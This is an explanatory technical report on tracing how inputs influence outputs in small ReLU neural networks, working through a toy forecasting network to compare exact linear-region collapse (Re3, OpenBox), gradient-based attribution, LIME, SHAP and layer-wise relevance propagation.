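# Tracing how input features influence the output through the layers of a small neural network

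## What a small network computes and what a trace should show

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers. It turns a list of input numbers, such as the temperature and the hour, into an output, such as a forecast of electricity use, by computing intermediate values. An automatic procedure called training sets the adjustable numbers to reduce the gap between the network's outputs and known answers. The finished formula is easy to evaluate but often hard to interpret, because no person chose those numbers. Tracing means following each input through the intermediate values to try to work out how it affected a single prediction. According to Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, without understanding how a network reaches its outputs, people struggle to diagnose failures, detect bias or satisfy regulators,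 and have little reason to trust the results in healthcare and finance.

### From inputs to output

Google's *Neural networks*, a page of its beginners' course in machine learning, starts from the simplest kind of predictor, the linear model:

y = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3

The x's are the inputs. Each w is a weight, which sets how strongly its input affects the sum and in which direction. The b is the bias, a constant added to the sum. A neural network computes more sums of this kind between the inputs and the output. Each neuron computes one of these intermediate sums. Neurons that use the same earlier values form a layer, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Google's example has three inputs and one hidden layer of four neurons, which makes 21 adjustable numbers: three weights and a bias for each hidden neuron, plus four weights and a bias for the output.

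With only those 21 numbers, the network can compute only what the linear model computes with four. A weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so extra layers don't help unless the network does more between them than add and multiply by constants. The activation function provides this extra step. Each neuron first computes its weighted sum plus bias, called the pre-activation. It then applies the activation function to get the activation, the value it passes on.

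This report uses the activation function ReLU (rectified linear unit). ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes ReLU as the most popular choice because it is simple and works well on many tasks. A neuron is active if its pre-activation is positive. Otherwise, it is inactive and passes on 0.

The forward pass computes the network's values layer by layer, from the inputs to the output. In an example from ESIEE Paris' university course page *Neural Networks*, three hidden neurons receive four measurements of a flower and compute the pre-activations 1.6, −0.75 and 2.05, which ReLU turns into 1.6, 0 and 2.05. A network with several outputs, such as one per species, computes each output from a different weighted sum of the same hidden neurons' values (University of Wisconsin–Madison lecture, 2024).

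### The example network

The following network has three inputs, two hidden layers and one output. Its weights are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short, not learned through training. The inputs x1, x2 and x3 represent temperature, hour and recent use, and the output y is a forecast of electricity use. Each input is on a scale from 0 to 4, so an hour of 1 does not mean one o'clock.

- First layer: h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x2 − 1)
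- Second layer: g1 = ReLU(h1 − h2 + 1), g2 = ReLU(h2 + h3)
- Output: y = 2·g1 + g2

An input missing from a neuron's formula has a weight of zero in that neuron. The forward pass below uses the input (2, 1, 1), which means a temperature of 2, an hour of 1 and a recent use of 1.

| Neuron | Weighted sum plus bias | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| h2 | 2 + 1 − 1 | 2 | 2 |
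| h3 | 1 − 1 − 1 | −1 | 0 |
| g1 | 2 − 2 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g2 | 2 + 0 | 2 | 2 |

The output is 2·1 + 2 = 4.

Without the ReLUs, the network would collapse into y = x1 − 2·x2 + x3 + 2, which gives 3 for the same input. The difference of 1 comes from h3, whose pre-activation of −1 would reach the output. There would also be much less disagreement about how to explain the collapsed version. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2017 comparison of procedures that give each input a share of the output, proves that all the methods it compares are equivalent on a linear model. The methods can give different results once neurons switch on and off.

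### Four meanings of "how much did it matter?"

The question of how much the hour mattered to a forecast of 4 could mean several things, and the answers differ even in a network this small. The table shows the output when one input changes from its value in (2, 1, 1) and the other two stay the same.

| Input changed | set to 0 | set to 1 | set to 2 | set to 3 | set to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
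| Temperature | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Hour | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Recent use | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

**Contribution** is the amount of the output, or of a neuron's value, credited to an input. Contributions to a first-layer neuron are easy to read off. The pre-activation of h2 is the sum of 2 from temperature, 1 from the hour and −1 from the bias. Contributions to the output require choosing a method, because temperature reaches the output by more than one route. One option is to compare each input with zero. Setting temperature to 0 lowers the output from 4 to 2, so temperature contributes 2. Setting the hour to 0 raises the output to 5, so the hour contributes −1. Recent use contributes nothing. These results depend on using zero as the comparison value. Compared with an hour of 3 instead, the hour contributes nothing, because the output is 4 in both cases.

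**Sensitivity** is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly, also called the partial derivative or gradient. Raising temperature from 2 to 2.1 raises the output from 4 to 4.1, raising the hour from 1 to 1.1 lowers it to 3.9, and raising recent use from 1 to 1.1 leaves it at 4. The sensitivities are therefore 1, −1 and 0. Temperature and hour have sensitivities of equal size, but temperature's contribution was twice the hour's in the comparison with zero.

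*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of climate and weather applications, distinguishes an input's contribution from the output's sensitivity to that input by their units. Contribution is measured in units of the output, and sensitivity in units of output per unit of input. In the paper's example, Y = sin(X1) + cos(X2), the first term adds 1 to the output at X1 = π/2, but its slope there is zero. An input can therefore contribute substantially at a point where small changes to it have almost no effect.

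**The effect of a large change** can differ from both sensitivity and contribution. Recent use looks irrelevant at (2, 1, 1) because its sensitivity is zero and so is its contribution against a reference of zero. But raising it to 4 increases the forecast from 4 to 6, because h3 becomes active once recent use exceeds the hour by more than 1. Based on the hour's sensitivity of −1, raising the hour by 3 should lower the output to 1, but the output is 5. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses the same kind of flat stretch to object to using gradients for credit. Its example is a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then levels off, after which the gradient gives the input no credit.

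One can measure how soon such surprises appear in a trained network. Barua and colleagues present their method as allowing exact what-if calculations, which hold as long as no neuron switches on or off. Inputs that share the same pattern of active and inactive neurons form a linear region, and the researchers estimated how far each test case lay from the edge of its region. One of their datasets, Iris, holds measurements of 150 flowers, 30 of which they kept for testing. With two hidden layers, 29 of the 30 could move by 0.01 standard deviations of an input without leaving their region, and 7 could move by 0.5. With three hidden layers, only 2 could move by 0.5. These figures are rough because, for neurons beyond the first layer, the formula measures distance in the previous layer's activations rather than in the inputs. Still, half a standard deviation is an ordinary difference between two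 flowers, and an explanation based on sensitivity would usually not hold for a change that large.

**A neuron's role over a whole dataset** may not match what it does in a single prediction. *Linear Lens* (Danish, Aziz and colleagues, 2026), a method for describing networks that forecast energy use, helps to give each neuron a role by multiplying each input by its weight into the neuron, taking the absolute value and averaging over all the samples. For example, in a dataset of just two inputs, (2, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 1), h2 has an activation of 2 both times. Temperature supplies two thirds of the total absolute contribution from the inputs in the first case and none in the second. Averaging the absolute products before calculating the shares gives temperature one third and the hour two thirds. Describing h2 as mainly an hour neuron would therefore be fair for the dataset but wrong for the first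 prediction.

The reverse also happens. In the prediction for (2, 1, 1), h3 is inactive and recent use makes no difference, but h3 would be active for about 28% of inputs spread evenly over their range.

Barua and colleagues found a comparable gap in a trained network with two hidden layers. Petal length and petal width were the leading inputs on average across the Iris test flowers, but sepal length led within one of the network's two largest regions, which held mostly versicolor flowers. They warn that pooling cases can hide how the network decides locally, as it does in their example. A dataset average is poor evidence about why one flower got its label, though it is reasonable to want one when auditing a model.

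### The complete computation as an explanation

The forward-pass table above is already a kind of explanation. It is correct and complete, and anyone can check that y = 4 by redoing the sums. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a record like this the "straightforward explanation" and note that it formally proves that the network gives this output for this input. They regard it as trivial because every network has one for every input. It is usually neither concise nor illuminating. Although such a record is not a good explanation, their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), concedes that it passes all their tests for a valid mechanistic one: it concerns the model itself, refers to parts that really exist, gives the causes step by step and could turn out false.

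The forward-pass table for the example network does not show that recent use starts to matter above 2, or that a later hour first lowers the forecast and then raises it. It is also not obvious from the table that temperature has no net effect on g1 here, because its effects through h1 and h2 cancel. A more useful account of the same prediction might read: near this input, the forecast rises one for one with temperature, through h2 and g2, falls one for one with the hour, and does not depend on recent use unless recent use exceeds the hour by more than 1. This account is shorter than the computation and gives more information about nearby cases.

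Much of that depends on shortness, and several authors tie understanding to it. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) argues that people can build compact working models where the world is simple, as with the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves, and probably cannot where the world is full of arbitrary detail, as in recognising everyday objects. On this view, having a trained network would not amount to understanding it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that understanding and compression go together, but sensibly add that a zip file is shorter than the original document and no easier to understand. *ILLC* (2025), a paper on simplifying networks by merging similar neurons, uses a measure of "cognitive complexity" that grows with the number of intermediate nodes a person must look at, and acknowledges that lowering it can make the explanation fit the network less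 well.

A trace has to leave things out, and what it should omit depends on its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who only wants to monitor or steer a model. At a minimum, a trace should give the direction and size of each input's effect, the neurons that carry it, and the range of inputs over which the account holds. It should also make clear whether "effect" means a contribution or a sensitivity. The complete computation remains important for checking whether a shorter account is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes.

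### What "small" means, and why small networks matter

The studies that trace networks this way use "small" loosely. Barua and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 8 neurons, two layers of 8 and 4, and three layers of 16, 8 and 4. Danish and colleagues worked with layers of 64 to 512 neurons. A fair working range is 8 to several hundred neurons, mostly in one to three hidden layers. Even networks at the low end can have too many parameters to take in at a glance. On a spam dataset with 57 inputs and two classes, the network with layers of 16, 8 and 4 has 1,110 weights and biases.

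Networks of this size suit data that comes as short rows of numbers, from tables or sensors. Barua and colleagues' datasets include 31,991 records of six motion readings from a phone, each labelled standing or walking, and 253,680 health survey entries for predicting diabetes. Test accuracy was above 80% throughout. Danish and colleagues forecast the hourly energy use of ten homes, residences and businesses from temperature, recent consumption, and the time and date.

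In that study, the plain layered network with 64 neurons had a lower average error than the one with 512 in all ten buildings. At its best size, a recurrent network, which processes the hours in sequence, forecast better than the small plain network in every building.

The stronger reason to use small networks is that people can check them. Barua and colleagues chose few neurons so that it would be clear which ones activate and how each input affects the output. The same calculations apply to larger networks, but looking at every result is much harder. In a network of five or even 28 hidden neurons, anyone with the weights can recompute each activation, set any neuron to zero and see how the output changes.

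## Exact tracing inside one linear region

A ReLU neuron outputs either its pre-activation or 0. Once we know which one each neuron outputs for a given input, we can replace each ReLU with its pre-activation or 0 accordingly and simplify the network to one linear formula in the input features. This formula gives the network's exact output for that input and for every other input in the same linear region, because those inputs activate the same neurons.

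### Collapsing the network into one formula

For the input (2, 1, 1), the only inactive neuron in the example network is h3. Replacing h3 with 0 and every other neuron with its pre-activation gives:

- h1 = x1, h2 = x1 + x2 − 1, h3 = 0
- g1 = h1 − h2 + 1 = 2 − x2
- g2 = h2 + h3 = x1 + x2 − 1
- y = 2·(2 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 1) = x1 − x2 + 3

The formula gives 2 − 1 + 3 = 4, the same as the forward pass. To derive it, we used the values 2, 1 and 1 only to find out which neurons were active, so it holds for the whole region.

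Barua and colleagues call their method ReLU Region Reasoning, or Re3, and do this algebra with matrices. Each layer gets a mask, a list with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. In the example, the masks are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1). Let W1, W2 and W3 be the tables of weights, with one row per neuron, and let b1, b2 and b3 be the biases. M1 and M2 are the masks written along the diagonal of a matrix, so that multiplying by them sets the rows of inactive neurons to zero. The collapsed weights A and the constant c are then:

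A = W3·M2·W2·M1·W1

c = b3 + W3·M2·b2 + W3·M2·W2·M1·b1

In the example, M1·W1 has the rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Multiplying by W2 gives (0, −1, 0) for g1 and (1, 1, 0) for g2. Both neurons are active, so M2 changes nothing, and the output weights 2 and 1 combine the two rows into (1, −1, 0). Applying the same steps to the biases gives 3.

The argument extends to any number of layers. The first layer's pre-activations are linear formulas in the inputs. A fixed mask keeps each formula or replaces it with 0. The next layer adds up multiples of the results, so its pre-activations are also linear formulas in the inputs.

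The masks also determine where the formula holds. Inside the region, each pre-activation is a linear formula in the inputs, so each unit's active or inactive state gives an inequality. For the masks above, the inequalities are x1 > 0, x1 + x2 > 1, x2 < 2 and x3 ≤ x2 + 1. (g2 and h2 give the same one.) Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that such a region is always a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. If two inputs lie in the same region, so does every point on the straight line between them. Comparing the masks at two inputs is therefore enough to check that the formula covers the change from one to the other.

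Five hidden neurons could produce 32 on/off patterns, but the example network produces only six for inputs between 0 and 4, ignoring the edges of that range. The last column assumes inputs are spread evenly over the range.

| Inactive neurons | Formula for y | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| h3 | x1 − x2 + 3 | 24% |
| none | x1 − 2·x2 + x3 + 2 | 23% |
| h3, g1 | x1 + x2 − 1 | 47% |
| g1 | x1 + x3 − 2 | 3% |
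| h2, h3, g2 | 2·x1 + 2 | 1% |
| h2 | 2·x1 − x2 + x3 + 1 | 2% |

A higher temperature raises the forecast in every region, while a later hour lowers it in some, raises it in one and has no effect in others. The six patterns here have six different formulas, but *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes that neighbouring patterns can share a formula, for example when an entire layer is inactive.

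### Contributions and the unassigned constant

Re3 calculates each input's contribution by multiplying its coefficient by its value. At (2, 1, 1), temperature contributes +2, the hour −1 and recent use 0, and the constant adds the remaining 3. The coefficients are also the sensitivities. As *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) notes, the mask is the derivative of ReLU, so the masked product is the gradient given by the chain rule. Multiplying each sensitivity by its input is an attribution method called gradient times input, which gives the same contributions as Re3 for a ReLU network's output.

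These contributions match the earlier ones, which came from setting each input to 0 in turn, because none of those changes leaves the region. The two methods disagree at (2, 3, 1). The formula there is x1 + x2 − 1, so gradient times input gives the hour a contribution of +3. But setting the hour to 0 raises the output from 4 to 5, so by that method its contribution is −1. Both calculations are correct. The formula applies only to the range in which a later hour raises the forecast, while the comparison with zero also covers the earlier range in which a later hour lowers the forecast.

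The constant of 3 is three quarters of the output at (2, 1, 1), and it comes entirely from the biases. The bias of g1 adds 2, and the bias of h2 adds 1 after passing through both second-layer neurons. The bias of h3 adds nothing because h3 is inactive. In an ordinary linear model, the constant is the same for every prediction, so comparisons between predictions can leave it out. In the example network, it ranges from −2 to 3, depending on which neurons the inputs activate. The inputs therefore help determine the constant, but gradient times input does not attribute any of it to them.

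Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019) point out in *Bias Also Matters* that attribution methods usually overlook this term, but it can carry a good deal of information. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that an image classifier using only the bias term correctly classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images. Guessing among the dataset's 100 classes would get about 1% right.

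*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) shows that a list with one number per input cannot both stay the same throughout a region and account for the whole output, because a linear formula has a constant as well as one coefficient per input. The paper instead reports the biases' contributions alongside those of the inputs. In the example, the inputs contribute +2, −1 and 0, the bias of h2 contributes +1, and the bias of g1 contributes +2. These values show where the constant comes from, but not which input switched those neurons on.

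The split between inputs and constant also depends on where zero falls on each input's scale. If the hour ran from 1 to 5 instead of from 0 to 4, the same moment would have an hour of 2, and the formula would become x1 − x2 + 4. The hour's contribution would be −2 and the constant 4, though the network would behave as before. This affects Re3's results because Barua and colleagues standardised their continuous inputs, which puts zero at the training average. Petal width therefore contributes nothing for a flower of average petal width, however steeply the output depends on it.

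### Zero contribution is not zero influence

Recent use has a coefficient of 0 at (2, 1, 1), so it contributes nothing there. But raising it from 1 to 4 activates h3, which lifts the output to 6, while the formula for (2, 1, 1) still gives 4. All the neurons are now active, so the correct formula is x1 − 2·x2 + x3 + 2.

Only temperature's contribution is unchanged. Recent use contributes +4 instead of 0. The hour's contribution goes from −1 to −2, although the hour is still 1, and the constant falls from 3 to 2. So changing one input can change another input's contribution. Recent use contributes zero in the formula at (2, 1, 1), but that formula applies only because recent use was low enough to keep h3 inactive. A complete trace of the prediction at (2, 1, 1) has to include the condition x3 ≤ x2 + 1 as well as the zero.

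Chu and colleagues' OpenBox method uses the coefficients of the local formula to explain a classification, and the coefficients of the inequalities that bound the region to explain why a case falls in it. It also drops redundant inequalities, such as the one for g2 in the example.

### How many regions a trained network uses

OpenBox came out more than seven years before Re3 and performs the same collapse. Its published algorithm goes through the training examples and computes a formula only when it finds a new pattern, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of examples. It does not enumerate every region, although Barua and colleagues describe it as a computationally demanding method that does. Re3 mainly adds multiplication by input values, contributions to class probabilities, and a set of measurements on trained networks.

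For those measurements, Barua and colleagues trained their networks on 80% of each of five tabular datasets and counted the regions that the training examples fell into.

| Dataset | Inputs | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers) | 4 | 12 | 17 | 35 |
| Seeds (wheat kernels) | 7 | 26 | 33 | 52 |
| Phone motion | 6 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 |
| Diabetes survey | 16 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 |
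| Spambase (emails) | 57 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 |

These counts are minimums, since a network can have regions that no training example reaches. In the three-layer network, the Spambase test emails fell into 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training email.

A region is only useful for summarising a model if many cases share it. In the one-layer diabetes network, two thirds of the test cases from the survey fell in a single region and so shared one formula. The three-layer spam network had about 3,700 training emails spread over 1,981 regions, fewer than two per region, and its most common formula covered 4% of the test emails. Each formula is exact for its own email but is of little use to an auditor looking at other emails. On images of handwritten digits, with raw pixels as inputs, the researchers found almost one region per image. Placing layers that extract visual features before the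 traced network reduced the number of regions by half to two thirds.

Training can reduce the number of activation patterns a network uses. Chu and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons to tell coats from pullovers and ankle boots from bags in small grey images. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sparse (mostly zero) cut the patterns in use from 78 to 3 for boots and bags, and from 23 to 18 for coats and pullovers, with almost no loss of test accuracy. In the constrained network for coats and pullovers, one region contained over 98% of the training images. *REALM* (2026) instead merges a fragmented network's regions into a few groups in which the network is approximately linear, which gives a shorter but inexact description.

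Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that, in a network with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space is proportional to the number of neurons. The number stayed close to that level when they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. They show that the exponential growth with depth and width described by Barua and colleagues is possible but not typical. Their result covers only lines, and the total across the whole input space can be far larger. The count along a line is the relevant one for someone who changes one input and wants to know how often the explanation will change.

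### How far the formula reaches

Re3 estimates how far an input can move before its formula stops applying. For each neuron, it divides the size of the pre-activation by the length of the neuron's weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), then takes the smallest result over all neurons. Beyond the first layer, this ratio measures distance in the previous layer's activations, which may differ from the distance between inputs.

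*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives the correct calculation, which divides by the length of the neuron's collapsed weights. These are the neuron's coefficients when its pre-activation is written as a formula in the inputs. The formula in Hanin and Rolnick is equivalent. The table compares the two calculations at (2, 1, 1).

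| Neuron | Size of pre-activation | Re3's formula | Distance between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| h2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| h3 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| g1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| g2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

In terms of the inputs, the pre-activation of g1 is 2 − x2, so only the hour, x2, can switch g1 off, and it has to rise by 1. Measuring the distance with g1's weights on h1 and h2 gives the wrong answer of 0.71, because the pre-activation is h1 − h2 + 1 and the weights 1 and −1 have length √2. The mistake doesn't affect the overall answer here, because h3 is 0.71 away from switching in any case.

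It could easily matter in another network, where Re3's formula could overstate the distance, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose a second-layer neuron has a pre-activation of 1 and a single incoming weight of 1, from a first-layer neuron that multiplies its input by 10. The formula gives a distance of 1, but the input has to move by only 0.1 to bring the pre-activation to zero.

With that reservation, the Iris results show that the explanations hold over shorter distances in the larger networks. The median distance was 0.145 standard deviations with two hidden layers and 0.109 with three, and the distance that nine in ten test flowers could move and keep the same explanation fell from 0.032 to 0.012. With one hidden layer, where the formula does measure distance between inputs, 8 test flowers could move by 0.5, only one more than with two layers.

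In the experiment by Barua and colleagues, the deeper networks also have more neurons (8, 12 and then 28), so the results cannot show whether the shrinkage comes from depth, as they conclude, or from the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick found that, in networks of various shapes, the typical distance to the nearest boundary is roughly inversely proportional to the number of neurons.

Even when correct, the distance to the nearest boundary is a cautious limit, because it assumes the input moves in the worst direction. From (2, 1, 1), the shortest way out of the region is to raise recent use by 0.5 and lower the hour by 0.5, but temperature alone can rise to 4 without switching any neuron. The old formula's error is also small just past a boundary. With recent use at 2.1, for example, the formula gives 4 and the network gives 4.1.

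Running the network again gives the effect of one specific change as exactly as Re3's what-if calculation does, and it works in every region. The formula is more useful for considering many changes at once, such as all the ways to raise a forecast by 1.

In a classifier, exact tracing can also show how small a change to the input would alter the decision. Croce and colleagues calculate the distance to the nearest point where two classes' scores are equal. If that point is nearer than the edge of the region, its distance is the size of the smallest change that alters the class. If the edge is nearer, no change smaller than the distance to the edge can alter the class.

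Ordinary training leaves that range too small to be useful, so Croce and colleagues added a penalty for training examples that lie close to a region boundary or a decision boundary. This enlarged the regions, and on some datasets they could calculate the smallest input change that alters the predicted class for up to 99% of test points. Barua and colleagues tried two standard penalties, one on activations and one on weights, and found inconsistent effects. The weight penalty sometimes increased the number of regions. Barua and colleagues suggest designing a penalty that targets the regions directly, which is similar to what Croce and colleagues had already done.

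### Comparison with LIME and SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) explains a prediction using only the network's inputs and outputs. It generates random variations of the input, records the network's prediction for each, and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients of that model serve as the explanation. Barua and colleagues compared Re3 with LIME and with SHAP, which estimates each input's share of a prediction from many combinations of inputs.

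In one experiment, Re3, LIME and SHAP each explained 15 test cases from each dataset 50 times with different random seeds, using the three-layer networks. Re3's rankings of the inputs had a correlation of 1.000 across runs on every dataset. LIME's correlations ranged from 0.09 on Spambase to 0.73 on the diabetes survey, and SHAP's from 0.51 to 0.94. Re3 has no random step, so the same weights and input always produce the same explanation. Any method without randomness would also score 1.000, so the score does not measure whether the rankings are accurate.

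The results for the other two methods are real findings. The LIME result on spam is alarming because someone who ran LIME twice on the same email could get two nearly unrelated rankings.

None of this shows whether an explanation would still hold after retraining. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that classifiers with similar accuracy on the same data can give quite different importance rankings under LIME and SHAP. Re3 can have the same problem, because new weights mean new formulas.

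Re3 also reproduced every prediction without error. This too follows from its construction, because the collapsed formula is the forward pass rearranged, and only a programming mistake or rounding could cause a mismatch. The match shows that the total is right, but many ways of dividing the credit give the same total. For example, giving the whole constant to temperature would make the contributions +5, −1 and 0, which also add up to 4. Barua and colleagues nevertheless take the match as assurance that Re3's reports about individual neurons reflect the network's decisions.

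A significance test in the paper has a similar weakness. It checks whether the top-ranked inputs are more important on average than the bottom-ranked ones, but the inputs were already ranked by importance.

The agreement between methods is more informative because it was not guaranteed. Averaged over each test set, Re3's rankings had correlations of 0.75 to 1.00 with SHAP's and 0.48 to 1.00 with LIME's. The paper's text reports perfect rank agreement on Iris at every depth, but its table gives 0.80 for LIME with two layers, which means two neighbouring inputs in the ranking swapped places. Iris is a weak test anyway, because a random ordering of its four inputs would match perfectly one time in 24. On Spambase, a harder test, the correlations were 0.79 to 0.85 with SHAP and 0.48 to 0.61 with LIME. Some of the gap with LIME is probably noise in LIME itself. LIME may also be measuring something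 different, because when its variations of an input spread over several regions, the resulting slope is an average over several formulas.

The comparison used contributions to class probabilities, which, unlike contributions to the output, are not exact. A classifier's last step, softmax, turns class scores into probabilities along a smooth curve, and Re3 multiplies each contribution by the slope of that curve. Suppose the example network's output of 4 were the difference between two classes' scores. The higher-scoring class would have a probability of 0.98, and the slope there would be about 0.018. Temperature's contribution of 2 would therefore become 0.035, but setting temperature to 0 would lower the probability by 0.10.

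Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test images from each clothing dataset. They set the few pixels that each method weighted most heavily to zero and measured how much the network's prediction changed. The predictions changed more with OpenBox's pixels. Its exactness didn't guarantee this result, because zeroing several pixels can move an image into another region, where the coefficients are different.

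### Networks with smooth activation functions

The collapse depends on ReLU being made of straight pieces. It also works for other piecewise linear activation functions, such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of replacing them with 0. Sigmoid and tanh are curved everywhere, so a network that uses them has no regions in which a linear formula is exact. The gradient at a point can still serve as an approximation nearby, but no boundary marks where the approximation fails. Chu and colleagues left smooth activations to future work.

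Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, obtains a linear map for such networks that exactly matches the output at a given input, but not how the output changes around it. For example, Swish, a smooth activation function used in some language models, multiplies z by sigmoid(z). At z = 2, sigmoid(z) is 0.881 and Swish gives 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid factor at 0.881 gives the linear function 0.881·z, which has exactly the right value at z = 2. But its slope is 0.881, while the slope of Swish there is 1.09, so at z = 2.1 the frozen version gives 1.850 and Swish gives 1.871.

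Golden freezes every nonlinear factor in a language model in this way, including the activation functions, the divisors that rescale each layer's values, and the attention weights, which set how much each word draws on the others. This leaves one matrix for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. Multiplying each matrix by its token's input numbers and adding the results reproduces the model's final internal output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. Golden demonstrates this for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

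The method needs layers without biases, because a bias would leave a constant unassigned. Many open models have such layers. As with Re3, the tiny error shows that the algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that each token receives the right credit.

The map is valid for only one prompt, so it has to be recalculated whenever a word changes. It also leaves out any influence a word has through changing the attention weights on other words, because the calculation holds those weights fixed.

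## Passing the output's value backwards layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network one layer at a time instead of collapsing it into a single formula. It starts with the output's value, which is 4 for the input (2, 1, 1), and divides that value among the neurons of the last hidden layer. It then divides each neuron's amount among the neurons that feed it, and continues back to the inputs. The amount a neuron or input receives is called its relevance.

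*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers and coloured each pixel by its relevance. Bach and colleagues define LRP by conservation, the requirement that the relevances in every layer add up to the output. Many ways of dividing the output meet this requirement, but they point out that some make little sense. Their counterexample divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution, which ignores whether the contribution is positive or negative.

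Using absolute shares at every layer of the example network gives temperature a relevance of 3, the hour 1 and recent use 0. These add up to the forecast of 4, as required. But the hour gets positive relevance, even though setting it to 0 would raise the forecast to 5. Under this rule, no input can receive relevance with the opposite sign to the output.

### The basic rule

The basic rule keeps the signs. Suppose neuron j has a pre-activation of z_j and a relevance of R_j. Neuron i in the previous layer has an activation of a_i and feeds j through the weight w_ij. From j, neuron i receives:

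(a_i·w_ij / z_j)·R_j

The fraction is i's signed contribution to j divided by j's total pre-activation. The relevance of i is the sum of what it receives from every neuron it feeds. The table shows this rule applied to the prediction at (2, 1, 1).

| Receives relevance | From | Calculation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | output | 2/4 × 4 | 2 |
| g2 | output | 2/4 × 4 | 2 |
| h1 | g1 | 2/1 × 2 | 4 |
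| h2 | g1 and g2 | −2/1 × 2 + 2/2 × 2 | −2 |
| h3 | g2 | 0/2 × 2 | 0 |
| Bias of g1 | g1 | 1/1 × 2 | 2 |
| Temperature | h1 and h2 | 2/2 × 4 + 2/2 × (−2) | 2 |
| Hour | h2 | 1/2 × (−2) | −1 |
| Recent use | h3 | h3 has nothing to pass on | 0 |
| Bias of h2 | h2 | −1/2 × (−2) | 1 |

The inputs receive +2, −1 and 0, and the biases receive the other 3, so the output's value is conserved only if the biases are counted. Bach and colleagues show that the neurons feeding into neuron j receive R_j·(1 − b_j/z_j) in total, where b_j is j's bias and z_j is its pre-activation. For g1, the bias and the pre-activation are both 1, so the total is zero, with h1 receiving +4 and h2 receiving −4.

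Bach and colleagues allow passing the biases' portion on to the inputs. Their simplest example, a linear model, divides the bias equally among the inputs. Splitting the 3 that way here would change the result to (3, 0, 1). Recent use would then get credit for the forecast even though small changes in it have no effect, and the hour's value would no longer be negative.

### Why the result matches the exact trace

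The basic rule gives the same contributions as the collapsed formula, x1 − x2 + 3, because each neuron's relevance divided by its activation equals the output's sensitivity to that neuron. This ratio is 4/2 = 2 for h1 and −2/2 = −1 for h2.

The match between relevance and gradient times input holds generally. An active ReLU neuron j has an activation equal to its pre-activation, so the rule divides its relevance R_j by its activation. Relevance per unit of activation therefore travels backwards through the weights exactly as the gradient does, starting from 1 at the output. An inactive neuron has an activation of 0, so it receives no relevance and passes none on. At the inputs, multiplying the gradient by the input's value gives the relevance. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on a simulated weather-like system, notes this equivalence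 and adds that the basic rule therefore implicitly compares each input with zero.

With smooth activation functions, LRP and gradient times input give different results. The basic LRP rule multiplies by the ratio of activation to pre-activation, while the gradient multiplies by the slope. For a tanh neuron with a pre-activation of 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the slope is 0.07, so LRP passes back almost seven times as much. Bach and colleagues used tanh in their network for handwritten digits, which had two hidden layers of 400 neurons, so their results there differed from gradient times input. For a small ReLU network, though, the basic rule adds no information about the inputs beyond what the exact trace gives. Its advantage is that it also calculates the relevance of each hidden neuron.

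### When contributions cancel

At g1, h1 contributes +2 and h2 contributes −2, and only the bias of 1 keeps the neuron active. Their shares of the pre-activation are 200% and −200%. Shares like these are correct for a sum whose parts nearly cancel, even though they look like errors.

Bach and colleagues warn that relevances can become unboundedly large when a pre-activation is close to zero, but in a ReLU network that uses the basic rule throughout, only the shares can grow this way. If the hour is 1.9 instead of 1, the pre-activation of g1 is 0.1 and h1's share is 2,000%. But the relevance of g1 shrinks to 0.2, so h1 still receives 4.

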